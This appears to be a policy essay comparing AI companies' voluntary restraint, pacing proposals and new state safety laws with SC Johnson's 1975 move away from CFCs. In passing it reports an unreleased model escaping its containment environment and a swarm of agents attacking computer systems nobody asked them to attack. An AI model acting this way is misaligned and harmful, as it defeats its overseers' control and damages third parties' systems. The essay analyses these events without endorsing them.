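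OpenAI did something similar in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company would soon release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. Anthropic's example had been public for five months and may have made this choice easier. But OpenAI also had its own thresholds and reasons to worry about hackers, so Anthropic's influence is uncertain, as is SC Johnson's influence on Mennen, which promised to drop CFCs a month after SC Johnson did.

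### Keeping a discovery secret

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, did not share the weaknesses.

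Anthropic publishes some such findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. The company held back in December, when a large part of the internet was relying on what had been broken.

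Secrecy of this kind only has to last until people have replaced the weak cryptography. Suppose the replacement takes 18 months and an attacker would need a year to find the same weakness. Publishing the method at once would leave systems exposed for up to 18 months, while keeping it secret would leave them exposed for six. If the attacker needs more than 18 months, secrecy prevents the harm entirely. If the attacker already knows the weakness, secrecy achieves nothing and may slow the defenders, because they know less about what to fix.

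Since two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third could find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs," and they planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies therefore used the risk that others would do the work instead as a reason to continue the research, while restricting what they published.

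SC Johnson's decision has little in common with an AI developer's decision to withhold a finding. The developer loses some scientific credit but gives up no product, and customers can't tell that it has withheld anything. Whatever influence SC Johnson had came from full-page advertisements.

### Slowing development

OpenAI also slowed its own work. In August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying that a pause in training and evaluation in September came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI." These may be the same pause or two separate ones.

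In November OpenAI moved from pausing by itself to asking for common limits. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure progress. On November 30, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) becomes relative to people.

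Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well it does this. The calculation starts from the probability *p* that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next:

loss = average of −log *p*

perplexity = e^loss

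A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty is equal to that of a choice between two equally likely options. Lower is better. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Developers would commit not to cross an agreed level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a specific milestone.

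Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), he welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The Rupture Brief gives an example from his figures. A limit on loss would have treated two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, as equals because both had a loss of about 0.904, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

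The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the same problem over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he pointed out that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A cap on pretraining at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the progress in between. Pretraining has improved a great deal since GPT-5.2, so a cap would restrict more now.

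Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among models whose makers publish the trained parameters, he found that those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best ones (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If leading companies' private models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He was not sure that they do, especially if developers responded to a cap by putting all their effort into the other stages.

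A limit on pretraining would give developers a direct reason to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path." The 1978 ban similarly left other CFC uses unrestricted, but most of the growth in those uses would have happened without the ban.

A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit. They still think the proposal would be good, though weaker than other ways of slowing development.

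One alternative is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. That requires a definition of "capabilities activities." *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) looks for one that would still work if companies relabeled their research to avoid it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but the limit would then also restrict safety research. In 1978 the agencies could name a class of compounds, and a chemist could test a can for them. AI is, if anything, moving further from having a target that can be named and tested for. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR, finds that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure.

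For an AI developer, slowing development is much closer to giving up a product than to changing its propellant. The developer can keep selling its existing models, just as SC Johnson kept selling polish when it left the British antiperspirant market, but customers want better models, and there is no harmless substitute for those. The developer would also give up more than SC Johnson did in Britain, because SC Johnson could rely on sales of furniture polish and an AI developer has few other products.

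### How the conditions compare

SC Johnson had several advantages in 1975, and AI developers share only some of them.

| Condition | SC Johnson's US sprays | Restricted release | Withheld findings | Slower development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready substitute | Hydrocarbons, in use for about 20 years | The same model with safeguards | New cryptography, once people install it | None |
| Cost to the company | Probably small | Later sales and some lost users | Mostly scientific credit | Possibly its lead |
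| Visible to buyers | Yes, on the label | Partly, when the model refuses | No | Only as later or weaker models |
| Gap for rivals to fill | Almost none | Demand from users the model refuses | The same discovery | The lead itself |
| What US government can do | Ban most CFC sprays under existing law | Enforce state disclosure rules | Advise on disclosure and speed up replacement | Little without new law |

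The costs are as hard to check as SC Johnson's were. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but he gives no amounts there. OpenAI's pause came when computing power was scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training could have freed computers for paying customers, so the net cost may have been lower than it looked. OpenAI's safety reasons could still have been sincere, as Sam Johnson's reasons could have been.

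Altman also gave a commercial reason. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. SC Johnson's "Use with confidence" label had the same purpose, but it was easier to believe because it made one factual claim about the contents of a can. A shopper can't look at an AI model and see how carefully the developer trained it.

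Ownership is becoming less favorable to restraint. The Johnson family could accept a loss without explaining it to anyone, but both AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but its new shareholders will still expect growth. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), an essay critical of industry self-regulation, Dave Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market while its chief executive called for slower development. Gillette's move away from CFCs suggests that a listed company can still show restraint when it expects customers or the law to demand it. Published accounts would also make the cost of restraint easier to see than it was at SC Johnson.

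### What developers promise if rivals do not hold back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei divided his proposals by whether Anthropic could carry them out alone. He committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, whatever its competitors did. His precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need the cooperation of other companies in democratic countries, and he warned that some forms of this cooperation were "legally challenging" without government support. His last step was coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

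Rivals that agree to hold back a product can break competition law. SC Johnson did not face this problem because it did not need an agreement with anyone. Slowing AI development may require government help, even when every company wants to slow down, because the companies would have to agree with each other.

Earlier safety policies made some restraint conditional on what competitors did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote that policy to separate what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped an earlier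 promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

Some of the companies' newer promises sound unconditional. OpenAI's leaders wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In his November essay, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

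DuPont pledged in 1975 to stop making CFCs if the evidence warranted it, but did not specify who would judge the evidence, and it took 13 years to act on the pledge. The AI companies' promises have the same weakness as long as each company decides for itself whether it still has control. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's November essays included outside checks, while Kaplan's reply did. Evaluators inside a company could at least report that it had crossed a limit, though they could not make it stop.

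### How voluntary frameworks became law

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would write such policies. A California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish theirs since January 2026. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

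New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

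The companies' earlier practice very probably influenced these laws. SB 53 requires the kind of document the leading developers were already publishing, so legislators could be confident that compliance was possible and affordable. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, which also suggests a requirement close to existing practice was easier to pass. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long advocated for risk assessment requirements and points to SB 53 for some of them. By contrast, there is little sign that SC Johnson's example shaped the 1978 rules.

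But the AI laws require much less than the CFC ban did. A developer that publishes a framework can still build the model. The nearest equivalent in the ozone case is the warning label, which the EPA rejected as a substitute for a ban. A dangerous model with a well-written safety framework can still harm people who never chose to use it. Voluntary practice may have helped the states pass laws quickly, but the resulting laws mostly require what the more careful companies were already doing. Illinois's audits are a partial exception.

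In September 2026, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Zachary Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord could delay legislation, as the West German and Swiss aerosol associations' joint promise may have done in 1977. It could also become the basis for a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

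Amodei wants Congress or other legislatures to go further. His November outline for legislation includes testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without adequate human control. A speed limit would be the first of these rules to resemble the 1978 ban, because it would restrict the activity as well as require companies to describe it.

### Whether rivals would cancel out the benefit

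Anthropic has made the replacement argument against pausing alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's first essay, reports the company's statement that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider public deliberation.

Restraint by a single company achieves less in AI development than it did with CFCs. Ozone loss depended on all companies' combined CFC releases, so each can that SC Johnson switched to butane helped a little. How advanced the world's best AI is depends on the leading developer. If that developer has a four-month lead and stops for a year, the frontier is delayed by at most four months, assuming its rivals continue at the same speed. If the developer in third place stops, the frontier is not delayed at all.

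Other AI risks do add up across companies. Amodei's main example of danger is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. If a developer contains its agents better, it removes its share of these accidents, even if every rival stays careless. Restricting a model's release also works partly in this way, though a determined hacker may use another company's model. Neither measure requires the developer to slow the whole field.

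The usual reply to the replacement argument is that restraint can show other companies what is possible. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top." A company demonstrates a responsible practice, and competition for employees, customers and good publicity pushes others to adopt it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

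That is Amodei's own account of his strategy, and he does not name the practices or the companies. The mechanism is believable, since AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. SC Johnson had nothing like it, because dropping CFCs was unlikely to draw Gillette's chemists to a furniture polish company. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else.

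Demonstrations may matter more in AI than they did in the aerosol industry, where other companies learned little from SC Johnson's switch. In April 2026, Anthropic doubted that any safeguards were good enough to put a Mythos-class model on general sale, but by June it was selling one. Competitors learned how short such a delay could be. They also learned that a company could hold back a dangerous ability and still have a product, which is useful to know if the safeguards hold.

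The exchange over perplexity is better documented than anything in the CFC case. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors, and linked to Amodei's essay when he explained why shared safety measures were urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and wrote that he was "responding in kind." No one has found a similar statement from Mennen or Bristol-Myers about SC Johnson. Outside pressure also played a part. Four days before Anthropic published its figures, Mowshowitz had publicly called on the company to follow OpenAI's example.

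However, both companies gave up only information, and publishing a graph is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. OpenAI's pause is a better test of whether a developer can slow down and stay competitive. By the end of November, the company had GPT-6.2, whose pretraining Mowshowitz described as a huge leap over GPT-5.2, and an even stronger model in-house. Rivals could conclude that a developer can pause without falling behind, or that this pause was too short to slow development much.
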